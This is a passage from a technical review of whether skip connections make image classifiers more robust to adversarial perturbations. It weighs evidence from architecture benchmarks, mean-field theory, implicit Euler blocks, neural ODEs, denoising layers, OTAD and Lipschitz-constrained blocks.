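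Batch normalisation often made ordinarily trained networks more vulnerable to attack, but after adversarial training it did at least as well as the group and instance normalisation that Huang and colleagues also tested. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 51.43% with batch normalisation, 51.23% with group normalisation and 49.34% with instance normalisation. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the figures were 16.25%, 13.01% and 8.18%. Huang and colleagues report no results without normalisation, so batch normalisation could still make adversarially trained networks less robust than using none.

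### Thousands of architectures trained against attacks

Neural architecture search automates the choice of operations in a network, so it can test more combinations than a researcher could by hand. A benchmark for it contains the results of training every network in a defined set. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024), Wu, Liu and colleagues released such a benchmark for adversarial training, called NAS-RobBench-201. It covers 6,466 architectures, each trained three times on each of three datasets with seven-step PGD at 8/255. The training took about 107,000 GPU hours.

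Each network repeats a small cell with four nodes joined by six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection, or "zeroize", which removes the edge. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, many of which define the same network. Counting duplicates, 4⁶ = 4,096 cells, about a quarter, contain no skip connection.

In the ten most robust architectures on CIFAR-10, the most common operation was a 3 × 3 convolution on five of the cell's six edges and a skip connection on the fourth edge. If the edges are numbered in the usual order for this set of networks, the fourth edge runs directly from the cell's input to its output. The most robust cells would then resemble residual blocks, with several convolutions and one skip connection around all of them.

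This supports the idea that one skip connection per cell is useful, but it doesn't show that skip connections have a special effect on robustness. Across the benchmark, networks ranked almost the same by clean accuracy as by accuracy under PGD (the rank correlation was 0.985, where 1 would mean an identical order). The skip connection could therefore be common among the most robust networks because it makes networks more accurate.

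A test of search algorithms suggests the same. The most robust architecture in the benchmark had 48.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. A local search guided only by clean accuracy found networks that averaged 47.8% under this attack, only about 0.3 points below the 48.1% reached by a search guided by accuracy under the attack. Even picking the network with the highest clean accuracy from 150 random ones gave an average of 47.0% under the attack.

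The benchmark could be used to test skip connections more directly. Suppose we fix the operations on five edges and change only the fourth from a skip connection to zeroize. Neither operation has any weights, so the two networks have the same number of parameters. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to fix the other five edges, so the benchmark contains up to 3,125 such pairs, less any duplicates. The average difference within the pairs would be much better evidence than the contents of the top ten. It would still cover only skip connections within cells, because these networks also use ordinary residual blocks to join their stages.

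Wu and colleagues also compared their results with a benchmark by Jung and colleagues, which covers the same architectures after ordinary training. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.977 for clean accuracy but 0.382 for accuracy under PGD at 8/255. An architecture that resists PGD relatively well after ordinary training may therefore do relatively badly after adversarial training.

One likely reason is that PGD at 8/255 leaves networks trained on clean images with so little accuracy that small, accidental differences determine their ranking. The ranking of VGG and ResNet after such training is therefore a poor guide to which would be more robust after adversarial training.

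A network found by automated search can be less robust than one designed by hand. Guo and colleagues found a network called RobNet by searching over the operations in a cell and the connections between them. When Huang and colleagues trained the large version of RobNet with TRADES, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.48%, compared with 51.66% for a WRN-28-10 of similar size.

### Do skip connections mainly make adversarial training work?

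Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, offer a theoretical reason why residual networks might do better after adversarial training even if the skip connection doesn't protect them directly. They argue that adversarial training shrinks the weights, which can stop a deep plain network, but not a residual one, from learning.

They analyse networks with L layers of N units, ReLU or similar activation functions, and random weights of variance σ_w²/N. The adversarial loss is the largest change in the output that a perturbation of size ε can cause, and training minimises the sum of this and the ordinary loss. They prove that

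adversarial loss ≤ ε · β · ω^(L/2)

where β depends on how we measure the perturbation and the output. With ReLU, ω is ½σ_w² for a plain network and 1 + ½σ_w² for a residual one. In simulations of random networks, the actual loss came close to this limit.

By this formula, residual networks have no advantage at the start of training. With σ_w² = 2, a common choice for ReLU, ω is 1 for the plain network and 2 for the residual one. Over 50 layers, the limit stays at ε · β for the plain network but grows by a factor of 2²⁵, about 34 million, for the residual one. A residual network can avoid most of this growth by starting with much smaller weights, but its limit can't fall below ε · β.

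The advantage appears when training begins. Training updates the weights using gradients that travel back through the layers, and each layer multiplies the average squared gradient by about ω. In a plain network, ω is the growth rate χ₁, which Schoenholz and colleagues found must stay close to 1 for a deep network to learn. Adversarial training shrinks the weights to make the output less sensitive to perturbations, and this lowers ω. In a plain network, ω falls below 1 and the gradients vanish. In a residual network, ω gets closer to 1 but stays above it, so the gradients don't vanish.

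The table shows an example with 50 layers. The plain network starts with σ_w² = 2 and the residual network with σ_w² = 0.02. Adversarial training then lowers both values by 10%.

| | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| ω at the start | 1 | 1.01 |
| ω after the weights shrink | 0.9 | 1.009 |
| Squared gradient after 50 layers, at the start | 1 | 1.64 |
| Squared gradient after 50 layers, after the weights shrink | 0.005 | 1.57 |

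The same fall in σ_w² cuts the plain network's squared gradient by 99.5% but changes the residual network's by only about 5%. Kumano and colleagues conclude that deep, narrow plain networks can't be adversarially trained, even with carefully chosen starting weights. Ordinary training doesn't have this limitation, and researchers have trained plain networks of 10,000 layers on clean images using suitable starting weights. The theory predicts that adversarial training works for residual networks even without carefully chosen starting weights.

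Width helps because ω depends on the sum of all squared weights divided by LN. In a wider network, each weight has a smaller effect on ω, so the adversarial loss pulls on it less and the same amount of training lowers ω less. Kumano and colleagues derive a similar result for a measure of how complex a function the network can represent. At training step t, this capacity is proportional to

L − tL²/N = L · (1 − tL/N)

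apart from constant factors. Greater depth raises the initial capacity but also makes it fall faster. A network with 100 layers of 1,000 units loses the same share of its capacity per step as one with 10 layers of 100 units, because L/N is 0.1 in both.

The theory makes no assumptions about the data, so it applies whether or not images lie near a manifold. But it assumes very wide layers and nearly random weights, which restricts it to the early stage of training. It also measures adversarial loss by the change in the output, much as TRADES does, instead of by whether the label is wrong. Kumano and colleagues report that, as they expected, width still had a significant effect on robustness after full training. Batch normalisation is a more serious complication because it rescales the signal after the weights have shrunk, which could prevent much of the predicted loss of gradient in the networks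 engineers use.

On this account, skip connections should matter most in deep, narrow networks and very little in shallow or wide ones. The near tie between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 fits this prediction, since VGG-16 has only 16 layers. The gap in Huang and colleagues' wide networks, which is probably only a few points, fits as well, although their use of batch normalisation could also explain it. It would also fit if some of their deep plain networks trained badly.

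Huang and colleagues' advice to make residual networks deeper and narrower can be reconciled with the theory's emphasis on width. They compared networks that need equal computation, so widening a network meant removing layers, and they found that robustness fell quickly once the networks became too deep and narrow. The theory describes the separate effects of depth and width and doesn't predict the best balance between them.

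The manifold argument instead predicts that a residual network should be more robust than a plain network that has trained equally well. Researchers could test this by measuring each network's accuracy on its own training images under attack, then comparing robustness on test images between networks that fit the training images equally well. If skip connections mainly help with training, the residual network should do better on the training images, but its advantage on test images should disappear in the matched pairs. If the advantage remained, especially against off-manifold perturbations, that would support the manifold argument. None of these studies reports such a test.

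### What a leaderboard can and can't show

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In December 2022, RobustResNet-A1 ranked seventh for CIFAR-10 at the perturbation limit of 8/255, with 63.70% accuracy. According to Huang and colleagues, the six networks above it were all versions of WRN-70-16 or WRN-106-16, with at least 14 times as many parameters. The order may have changed in the almost four years since. A leaderboard like this is a poor guide to whether skip connections help, because all seven leading networks had them.

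Much of the progress until then came from training methods and data. The table separates some of the contributions, using AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 that Huang and colleagues report.

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, both with TRADES | 51.66% | 52.80% | 1.1 points |
| Design: from WRN-28-10 to RobustResNet-A1, both with TRADES | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.8 points |
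| Training: a longer and improved method for WRN-28-10 | 51.66% | 57.50% | 5.8 points |
| Data: 500,000 more images for RobustResNet-A1 | 59.39% | 63.70% | 4.3 points |

The improved training method in the third row averages the weights over the course of training and uses CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The gains are approximate, because some of the results come from different research groups and the two runs in the last row may differ in other ways. They also can't simply be added together, since going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 1.1 points with the basic method but 2.6 with the improved one. Skip connections can't explain any of these gains, because the networks had them before and after each change.

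The popularity of Wide-ResNets also reinforces itself. Researchers usually test new training methods on a Wide-ResNet to compare the results with earlier ones, and they choose the learning rate, weight decay and other settings to suit that network. A plain network later trained with the same settings may do worse because nobody has tuned them for it.

Even without this handicap, residual networks would have an advantage because they have more entries. Suppose that skip connections make no difference and that robust accuracy averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points depending on the training method. The best of 50 residual entries would score about 66.7% on average, and the best of two plain entries about 61.7%. Residual networks would lead by five points only because more groups had tried them.

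An engineer can still reasonably choose a leading Wide-ResNet from the leaderboard, whatever the reason for its success. Only a matched comparison could show what its skip connections contribute. Huang and colleagues' test of a plain design comes close to this, but they trained the network only with the basic method and attacked it only with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner loss.

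## Does changing the residual connection change robustness?

If skip connections make a network robust, changing how a block combines its input with its residual branch should change robustness predictably. Researchers have scaled down the branch, computed each block's output by a more stable method, replaced the blocks with a differential equation, and added parts that move representations back towards the manifold. Most of these changes add a constraint that ordinary residual networks lack, and the largest reported gains mostly disappeared under a better attack.

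### Smaller steps

An ordinary residual block corresponds to an Euler step of length 1. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust ResNet*, introduced a step factor h, so that each block computes x + hF(x). They prove a limit on how far noise can spread. If noise changes each branch's output by at most W, then noise of length ε at the input has a length of at most

ε + hDW

after D blocks. Their deepest network has 218 layers, or 108 blocks. With W = 1, reducing h from 1 to 0.1 lowers the limit from ε + 108 to ε + 10.8.

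This limit is not very informative for small perturbations, because W stays the same however small ε is. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation can grow 109 times even under the lower limit. The (1 + L)ᴺ limit is more informative. If each branch has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, 108 blocks can enlarge a perturbation by a factor of at most 1.1¹⁰⁸ ≈ 29,500 with h = 1, but only 1.01¹⁰⁸ ≈ 2.9 with h = 0.1.

However, training can cancel this benefit. If F(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), multiplying W₂ by ten exactly compensates for a step factor of h = 0.1. The network can therefore compute the same functions with or without the step factor, but the factor changes where training starts and how fast the weights move, as the different starting weights did in Yu and Tomasi's experiments.

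In two runs with h = 1, the average weights in one early layer were 51 and 106. With h = 0.1, they were 4.5 and 4.1, so the weights did not grow to compensate for the smaller h. But these networks use batch normalisation, so smaller weights don't prove that the branches had less influence.

To test robustness, Zhang and colleagues trained the 218-layer network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and tested it on clean images. They did the same with a 49-layer network on news articles, replacing some characters in the training texts. In both cases, h = 0.1 gave higher accuracy than h = 1 at every noise level. These experiments measured how well the networks learned from noisy data, not how well trained networks withstand noise, and they included no adversarial attacks. The 218-layer network with h = 1 also did poorly after training on clean images, so its lower accuracy after noisy training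 may have the same cause.

Zhang and colleagues also tried values of h from 0.001 to 20 on CIFAR-10. The best value was near 0.1 for networks with 110 and 218 layers, while a 20-layer network did well with anything from 0.1 to 2. With h at 5 or more, training the 110-layer network often failed. With h = 0.001, training was very consistent, but accuracy fell because the blocks hardly changed their input. At h = 0, a block is only a skip connection, which neither amplifies noise nor helps classify the image.

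These results are good evidence that a skip connection with a weak branch makes deep networks easier to train, but they don't show whether it makes the networks more resistant to perturbed images.

### Explicit and implicit steps

Euler's method can make small errors grow even when the motion it approximates would make them shrink. Consider the equation dx/dt = −λx, in which every point moves towards zero. The explicit Euler method, which ordinary residual blocks resemble, uses the velocity at the start of each step:

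xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − hλxₖ = (1 − hλ)xₖ

The implicit method uses the velocity at the end of the step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − hλxₖ₊₁, and therefore xₖ₊₁ = xₖ / (1 + hλ)

For λ = 2.1, the table shows what remains of a perturbation of 0.1 after ten units of time.

| Method | Factor per step | Remaining perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | — | 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Explicit, ten steps of length 1 | −1.1 | 0.26 |
| Explicit, 100 steps of length 0.1 | 0.79 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹² |
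| Implicit, ten steps of length 1 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

*Implicit Euler Skip Connections* (Li, He and Lin, 2020) uses this difference to modify residual networks. An implicit block must output a y that satisfies y = x + F(y). The paper's block starts from the ordinary output x + F(x), then takes one or more gradient steps to reduce the squared error ‖y − x − F(y)‖².

For F(x) = −2.1x and x = 1, the ordinary output is −1.1 and the exact implicit output is 0.32. A single gradient step of size 0.05, which Li and colleagues used in some experiments, moves the ordinary output to 0.27. A weaker branch gets a much smaller correction. For F(x) = −0.1x, the same step moves the output only from 0.9 to 0.901, while the exact implicit output is 0.909.

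The implicit method is not always more stable. If F(x) = 0.5x, an ordinary block multiplies a perturbation by 1.5, and an exact implicit block multiplies it by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Li and colleagues prove that the implicit network is at least as likely as the ordinary one to keep perturbations from growing in any block. But they assume that the branches' Jacobians have the same distribution in both networks, which might not hold after training.

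The measured gains were small. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, changing a 50-layer network's skip connections raised its accuracy under FGSM at 1/255 from 67.89% to 68.69%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 91.65% to 92.22%, so both networks kept about 74% of their clean accuracy under attack. The table shows results after adversarial training, under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network and training | Clean, ordinary | Clean, implicit | PGD, ordinary | PGD, implicit |
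|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 80.12% | 80.14% | 39.89% | 40.91% |
| ResNet-34, PGD training | 82.41% | 82.50% | 42.67% | 43.89% |
| ResNet-50, PGD training | 83.83% | 84.49% | 44.07% | 45.31% |
| Wide-ResNet-34, TRADES | 84.95% | 85.62% | 55.50% | 58.06% |

The gain for the Wide-ResNet is only 1.5 points if the baseline is the 56.61% that the TRADES paper reported for the same architecture. The implicit version also had about 5% more parameters.

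Li and colleagues checked whether extra computation could explain the gains. They made a ResNet-34 deeper by using some of its weights twice, which raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.09 points, compared with 1.16 for the implicit version. More gradient steps per block also increased robust accuracy and barely changed clean accuracy. This fits their explanation, although they did not test the networks with AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack. Since both versions have skip connections, the results suggest a more stable update adds a little robustness that the ordinary skip connection doesn't provide.

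### Neural ODEs

A neural ODE replaces the stack of blocks with a differential equation, dx/dt = v(x, t), where a small network computes the velocity v. A numerical solver then computes each image's path. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) proposes keeping neighbouring paths close together by making the velocity independent of t and adding a training loss that pushes the representations toward a steady state.

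For example, under dx/dt = −x, a point that starts at 1.1 reaches 1 after about 0.095 units of time. From then on, it follows the same path as a point that started at 1, but 0.095 units later. If both points have almost stopped by the end, this delay makes little difference. But an image has many dimensions, so most perturbations move the input to a different path rather than to an earlier point on the same one.

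*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 2019 study found neural ODEs more robust than ordinary convolutional networks after training on clean images, but much less robust than adversarially trained networks. Huang, Yu and colleagues, who are not the group that designed RobustResNet, then built a neural ODE with a stronger stability guarantee. Like Zhang and Schaeffer's ResNet-S, it uses each weight matrix twice, the second time transposed and with a minus sign. Without the activation function, it would only rotate the representation, so a perturbation would keep its length.

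They prove that a small enough perturbation stays small no matter how long the motion lasts, but the theorem doesn't establish whether 8/255 is small enough. Still, the results of an initial test looked very strong. After ordinary training, a ten-layer ResNet with one of these stable blocks in place of its first layer reached 62.35% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 0.031 (about 8/255). The same ResNet without the block reached 45.24% after adversarial training with TRADES.

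They then used the block in a larger network and changed the solver. Some solvers take steps of fixed length, while others adjust the length to keep their estimated error within a set tolerance.

| Network | Solver | Clean | 20-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stable block | Euler, fixed steps | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| With stable block | Fourth-order, fixed steps | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
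| With stable block | Adaptive, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| With stable block | Adaptive, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Euler, fixed steps | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Adaptive, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |

An adaptive solver takes different step lengths for slightly different images, which disturbs the gradient that PGD follows. A higher tolerance allows larger disturbances, and it also made the network look more robust in these tests. Huang and colleagues conclude that the apparent robustness comes mainly from gradient masking.

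The Euler version could have failed for another reason. If the exact motion is a rotation at a rate of 1, an explicit Euler step of length 1 makes a perturbation √2 times longer, so the guarantee no longer holds. But the fourth-order solver would slightly shrink a perturbation in this example, and its network also fell to 0%. The adaptive networks also failed against a Carlini–Wagner attack and against SPSA, which estimates the direction of change without using the network's gradient. These failures are better evidence of masking than the solver comparison alone.

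Researchers have continued to add stability conditions to neural ODEs. *FxTS-Net* (2024) describes methods that make neighbouring paths converge or pull representations towards an equilibrium, and proposes one that makes representations settle within a fixed time. All of these methods get stability from a condition on the velocity, which the residual form alone doesn't impose.

### Moving representations back to the manifold

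In the two-dimensional example, ordinary residual blocks left an off-manifold perturbation almost unchanged. In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) tried to remove such perturbations with denoising autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct a clean signal from a noisy copy. They placed the autoencoders between the layers of a classifier because they expected the manifold to be flatter there than among the original images.

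Denoising can move a perturbed representation back toward the data manifold. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 along the manifold and 0.01 across it, and the training noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best reconstruction multiplies each coordinate by s²/(s² + σ²), where s is the data's standard deviation in that direction and σ is the noise's. This factor is 0.99 along the manifold and 0.0099 across it, so the autoencoder removes about 99% of an off-manifold perturbation and keeps nearly all the useful signal.

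Lamb and colleagues trained each autoencoder on two tasks. The first was to reconstruct clean representations after random noise was added, which teaches the autoencoder where the clean data lie. The second was to turn the representation of an adversarial image into that of the clean image. They also used adversarial training on the classifier itself. On MNIST, adversarial training alone gave 96.36% accuracy under FGSM attacks of size 0.3. Adding autoencoders trained only on the random-noise task gave 96.46%, and adding the adversarial task raised this to 97.69%, so almost all of the gain came from teaching the autoencoders to undo attacks.

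In a transfer attack on MNIST, the extra layers alone accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement over adversarial training. Accuracy was 93.83% with adversarial training, 96.98% after adding the extra layers without either reconstruction task, and 97.82% with both tasks. Lamb and colleagues also found that switching the activation function to leaky ReLU raised the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training under FGSM to 99.2%, higher than any of their fortified networks achieved in that test.

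On CIFAR-10, fortification raised accuracy from 79.34% to 81.80% under FGSM at 0.03 and from 79.57% to 80.47% at 0.3. A limit of 0.3 allows changes of about 77 brightness steps, so both kinds of network should have been much less accurate there than at 0.03. Lamb and colleagues trained each network on the same one-step attack that they used to test it, so the network may have learned to make that attack fail without becoming robust.

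Their PGD tests are more convincing, though they used only simple images. With a limit of 0.1, accuracy rose from 96.98% to 98.09% on MNIST and from 77.90% to 79.54% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. PGD also reduced accuracy to zero when the limit was large enough, which is some evidence against masking. Lamb and colleagues say they have shown a benefit only in combination with adversarial training. The results support learning to undo perturbations, which the skip connection does not do.

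### OTAD

Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024) base a defence called OTAD on Gai and Zhang's optimal transport theory. They accept that a residual network can remain vulnerable to small perturbations even if it has learned an optimal transport map. OTAD therefore uses the residual network to assign a final representation to each training image, but classifies new images with a different procedure.

The procedure finds the new image's nearest training images, usually ten, and calculates a representation that fits theirs. In one dimension, an optimal transport map never reverses the order of two points, and OTAD also limits how steep the map can be. Suppose two training images at 0 and 1 have representations 0 and 2, and the maximum slope is 2. A new image at 0.4 can have a representation of at most 0 + 2 · 0.4 = 0.8 and at least 2 − 2 · 0.6 = 0.8, so it must be 0.8.

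This limit holds while the neighbours stay the same. If a perturbation changes which training images are nearest, the procedure solves a different problem and its answer can change abruptly. On CIFAR-10, choosing neighbours by ordinary distance between images also gave poor matches, and accuracy on clean images was only about 40%. Gai and colleagues therefore trained another network to find better neighbours, which gives an attacker a new target.

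The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with two of these search networks under perturbations of length 0.5. The basic procedure has no usable gradient, so the PGD attack uses the original classifier's gradient. The AutoAttack results are for a faster version in which a neural network approximates the calculation.

| Attack | Small ResNet finds neighbours | Attention layer finds neighbours |
|---|---|---|
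| None | 91.2% | 60.6% |
| PGD with borrowed gradient | 86.1% | 59.0% |
| AutoAttack on the faster version | 76.3% | 31.3% |
| PGD on the search network | 9.5% | 49.6% |

The version of OTAD that looked best fell to 9.5% accuracy when the attack targeted its search network, while an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 71.7% under AutoAttack. Gai and colleagues report this weakness. They suggest that OTAD is hard to attack if the search network is secret, but an attacker who knows the whole system can still defeat it.

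Another experiment suggests that the transport calculation provides only part of the apparent robustness. The faster version still had 65.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 76.3%, when it was trained to reproduce the original classifier's representations instead of the results of this calculation. The neighbour search may account for much of the remaining robustness.

On MNIST, OTAD needs no search network, but its measured accuracy still depends heavily on the attack. For perturbations of length 3, accuracy was 94.7% under PGD with the borrowed gradient and 41.6% under a random search with 2,000 queries. This gap is a clear sign of gradient masking, so the lower figure is much closer to OTAD's true robustness, though a better attack might reduce it further.

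Gai and colleagues also provide one of the few matched comparisons. They built one version of OTAD from a residual network with five fully connected blocks and another from the same network without skip connections. The two underlying networks had nearly equal clean accuracy. The table shows OTAD's results under a random search with 500 queries.

| Dataset and perturbation length | Network | Clean | Under attack | Share of accuracy kept |
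|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 | Residual | 96.3% | 56.3% | 58% |
| MNIST, 3 | Plain | 97.2% | 59.3% | 61% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | Residual | 85.4% | 56.1% | 66% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | Plain | 86.0% | 47.6% | 55% |

The plain version was slightly more robust on MNIST, and the residual one was clearly more robust on Fashion-MNIST. Gai and colleagues take the Fashion-MNIST result as evidence that skip connections help with harder data. That result is the better evidence for their theory because the clean accuracies are so close. But 500 queries are too few for a firm conclusion, since 2,000 queries lowered the residual version's accuracy on MNIST by another 15 points. The comparison also tests how useful the two networks' representations are to OTAD, not how well the networks themselves resist an attack.

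### Blocks with a guaranteed limit

The only way to guarantee that a block never enlarges a perturbation is to keep its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. ResNet-S meets this condition only if its weight matrix A stays small enough. We can build the condition into the block by dividing by ‖A‖²:

y = x − (2 / ‖A‖²) · Aᵀ · ReLU(Ax + b)

Suppose A multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 3 and the vertical one by 1, so ‖A‖² = 9. If both units are active, the block multiplies a small horizontal perturbation by 1 − (2/9) · 9 = −1 and a vertical one by 1 − 2/9 ≈ 0.78. If a unit is inactive, the factor for its coordinate is 1. The perturbation therefore never gets longer, whatever weights the network learns.

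If every layer meets this condition, the network's scores can move by at most the length of the perturbation, so the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times that length. If the correct class leads by 0.9, no perturbation shorter than 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.64 can change the predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a lead large enough to rule out a label change from any perturbation up to a chosen size. Unlike accuracy under an attack, it is a lower limit on robust accuracy, so a stronger attack can't reduce it.

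A plain layer can satisfy the same condition if we divide its weight matrix W by ‖W‖, but this may shrink the signal. In a wide layer with random weights, ReLU(Wx)/‖W‖ is typically about 0.35 times as long as x. Ten such layers reduce the signal to about 0.003% of its original length, while ten of the residual blocks above, with random weights and no constants b, leave about 15%. Since the certificate depends on the absolute gap between scores, a skip connection could help a constrained network by preserving more of the signal.

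Plain networks can also avoid this loss by using orthogonal weight matrices, which change a signal's direction but keep its length. SOC+, one of the networks that Gai and colleagues compared with OTAD, uses orthogonal convolutions. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 77.8% of clean images and 41.8% of images under AutoAttack with perturbations of length 0.5. Its certified accuracy at that length therefore can't be higher than 41.8% on the same images. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 71.7% accuracy under attack, but without any guarantee.
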